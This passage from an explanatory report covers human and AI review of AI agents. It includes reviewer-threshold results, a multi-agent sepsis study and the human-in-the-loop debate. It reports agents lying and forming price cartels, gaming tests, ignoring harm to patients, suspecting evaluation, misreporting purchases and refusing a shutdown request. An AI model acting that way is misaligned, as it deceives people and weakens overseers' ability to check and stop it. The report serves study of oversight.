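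Sixteen agent systems each worked through 750 cases. The researchers used half the cases to choose the thresholds and the other half to test them. They set a target of 76% and assumed that 90% of reviewed cases would end up right. The table shows seven of the systems. Accuracy alone comes from the first half of the cases, and the other results come from the second half.

| System | Accuracy alone | Cases sent to a person | Estimated reliability with review | Passed at 76%? |
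|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 21.3% | 84.3% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 22.4% | 83.9% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | Yes |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 65.9% | 67.7% | 86.0% | Yes |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | No |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | Only with full review |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 are almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needs about a third more review because its stated confidence is a poorer guide to which of its answers are wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence levels, so no threshold worked short of reviewing everything. GLM-5.2 appears to need the least review and just clears the target on average, but the lower end of its interval is 72.5%, so it could have met the target by luck.

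A 76% target means almost one audit in four may be wrong, which few hospitals would accept. At a target of 85%, every system needs a person to review more than 90% of cases, partly because the assumptions of 90% reviewer accuracy and a five-point margin leave almost no room for unreviewed work.

The researchers assumed the 90% without measuring it, and experiments on reviewers give reason to doubt it. Sonnet 5's results imply that about 84% of the audits it kept were right. If its overall accuracy was the same in both halves, only about 46% of those it passed to a person were right. To raise that to 90%, reviewers would have to correct about four fifths of the errors without spoiling any correct answers. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* fixed 39% of silent defects. At that rate, about 67% of the reviewed audits would be right, slightly below the 67.7% that Sonnet 5 needs to pass. This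 estimate is rough, and clinicians who redo an audit from the records may do much better than people who read through finished work. A firm can measure its own reviewers' accuracy by giving them cases with known answers.

The procedure is easiest to apply when people review finished work, because the researchers can replay saved results with different thresholds. If a person steps in halfway through a negotiation, that changes what happens afterwards, so the firm has to test each arrangement live. It also has to repeat the test whenever a change of model or tools could alter the agent's work.

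### AI models that review other models' work

Another model can do the review when there are too few people, but models tend to make the same mistakes as each other. Kim and colleagues (2025) and Kohli (2026) both found this, and the AI "CEO" in Project Vend is an example.

A model can still find flagrant faults in another model from the same family. Andon Labs' founders say in the Latent Space interview that they used to ask Claude Code whether anything interesting had happened in the Vending-Bench records. It repeatedly described uninteresting things as very interesting, but then correctly reported that Opus 4.6 had lied repeatedly and formed price cartels. The reports were useful because the founders read them and could tell false alarms from real ones.

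An agent can also optimize for passing a fixed check. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) points out that when agents both write and test software, their goal is to pass the tests, which is different from serving the user. Similarly, a purchasing agent rewarded for getting its emails past a checker could learn which wording passes.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents catch each other's safety problems when they work on the same project. They gave the same job either to a single agent or to a manager agent with eight programmer agents, all running on the same Claude model. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no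 more than $1,000 per patient on average.

The two goals conflict. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27. At $4,000 per treatment and $500 per discharge, the average cost would be at least $1,445 per patient. The agents had to choose between missing patients and overspending, and teams missed more patients than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and about 1 point with Sonnet 4.6.

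On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A firm therefore can't predict how a team will behave from the model's general ability or from its results on a different job.

In the sepsis task, teams did worse than single agents mainly because of diffusion of responsibility. Each programmer agent had one part to write, and teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data and notice that it was missing patients. Agents in teams that did notice were more likely to ignore the problem, explain it away or leave it to someone else. Across the five models, single agents scored about 24 points higher than teams. The difference fell to about 4 points once the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it. In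 the news task, diffusion of responsibility clearly explained the difference only for Opus 4.7.

Srinivasan and colleagues found that having the agents review each other's work did not consistently close the gap. They tried a separate reviewer for each programmer, review among the programmers, and review by the manager, each with and without instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. Adding a safety lead, an agent responsible for the safety of the finished program and allowed to change any part of it, worked better. So did having the manager write a safety document before dividing up the work.

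| Arrangement in the sepsis task | Gain in sepsis cases caught, compared with the ordinary team |
|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 points, which could be chance |
| Safety document | 15 points |
| Single agent | 24 points |
| Safety lead | 26 points |
| Safety lead and document | 32 points |

The combination was also the most reliable in the news task, though it only partly closed the gap for Opus 4.6. An independent ethics lead helped in a similar way in a third set of tasks, which involved writing consulting proposals.

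The study covers only Claude models, and Claude also graded the proposals and classified the agents' behaviour. It also included no hidden legal breaches, since the agents knew the safety goal from the start. But the results suggest a firm should do more than add reviewers. If one agent writes the shop's adverts, another sets prices and a third deals with suppliers, each could do its own part correctly and leave the others to deal with the misleading discount. One agent or person needs the job of checking the whole offer and the authority to stop it.

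### The dispute over keeping people in the loop

Andon Labs' founders doubt that human approval will work for long. The company's profile on its investor's website, Y Combinator's *Andon Labs*, calls safety from humans in the loop "a mirage". According to Business Today's *No human here, AI is the boss! Inside Stockholm’s unusual cafe* (2026), the founders think human approval won't hold up at scale, and that the question that matters is how to align AI systems that will eventually run things on their own. Aligning an agent means getting it to pursue what people actually want.

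Their argument is partly economic. In *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Lukas Petersson warns established companies that rivals with almost no human staff could undercut them. A firm that waits for a person's approval would then lose business to one that doesn't. Goryachev (2026) cites a Gartner survey of 469 chief executives and other senior leaders in which 27% expected their organisations to run mainly without human intervention by the end of 2028.

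Others would redesign the work so that people can still supervise it. Mitchell and colleagues propose breaks, rotation, planted errors and regular practice without AI. In *Human-in-the-Loop Is Non-Negotiable*, Brown (2026) writes about self-driving cars, where a small mistake can kill. Brown treats human oversight as essential and sees where to place it as the open question. In *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents*, Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026) want agents to be given more autonomy in stages, as people validate what the agents can do.

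Neither side thinks that people can approve every action, and the low catch rates in experiments support this view. The two sides disagree about whether people should keep making the consequential decisions, and about what could take people's place.

Andon Labs' practice is closer to the second group's advice than its profile implies. Its staff reviewed Luna's decision to dismiss an employee and carried it out. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) quotes the founders as wanting to run such businesses first "while monitoring every interaction". The monitoring is consistent with their view, since they are predicting what will happen at scale and their experiments are small. But it means their shops provide no evidence that a business can run without human review.

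Someone also has to check that agents are trustworthy. When Opus 4.7 was among the newest models, the founders said that Claude models were getting worse in Vending-Bench while OpenAI's behaved well. By September, Opus 5.5 was refusing to join cartels and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol was lying to suppliers. A firm that had chosen its agent based on the earlier results would have had to test again within months. Testing is also getting harder because models may suspect that they are being tested, as Fable 5.2 did for a year.

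An agent that resists manipulation can still make mistakes in routine work. Before a conference in June 2026, about 25 *Fortune* journalists tried to trick Vendo, an Andon Labs agent that was buying supplies for the event. Vendo refused to buy firearms and rejected a forged letter on hotel stationery, doing much better than Claudius had in 2025. But it lost track of orders when dozens of requests arrived together, and it recorded items as bought when they weren't.

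Vendo also refused when a journalist asked it to shut itself down and hand control to a person. Lichtenberg reports that this gave Petersson pause. The refusal may have been correct, because a stranger shouldn't be able to switch off a company's agent. But the owner needs a way to stop the agent that doesn't depend on its consent, however well it usually behaves.

Petersson recommends that large companies let an AI run a shadow copy of the business alongside the real one and look at where it fails. People would stay in charge while the company collects evidence about the agent. This would work well for bookkeeping, where staff can compare two sets of accounts. It would work less well for buying phone chargers, because no supplier would receive or answer the shadow agent's emails. To find out how the agent negotiates, the company would have to let it write to real suppliers and have someone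 read what it sends.
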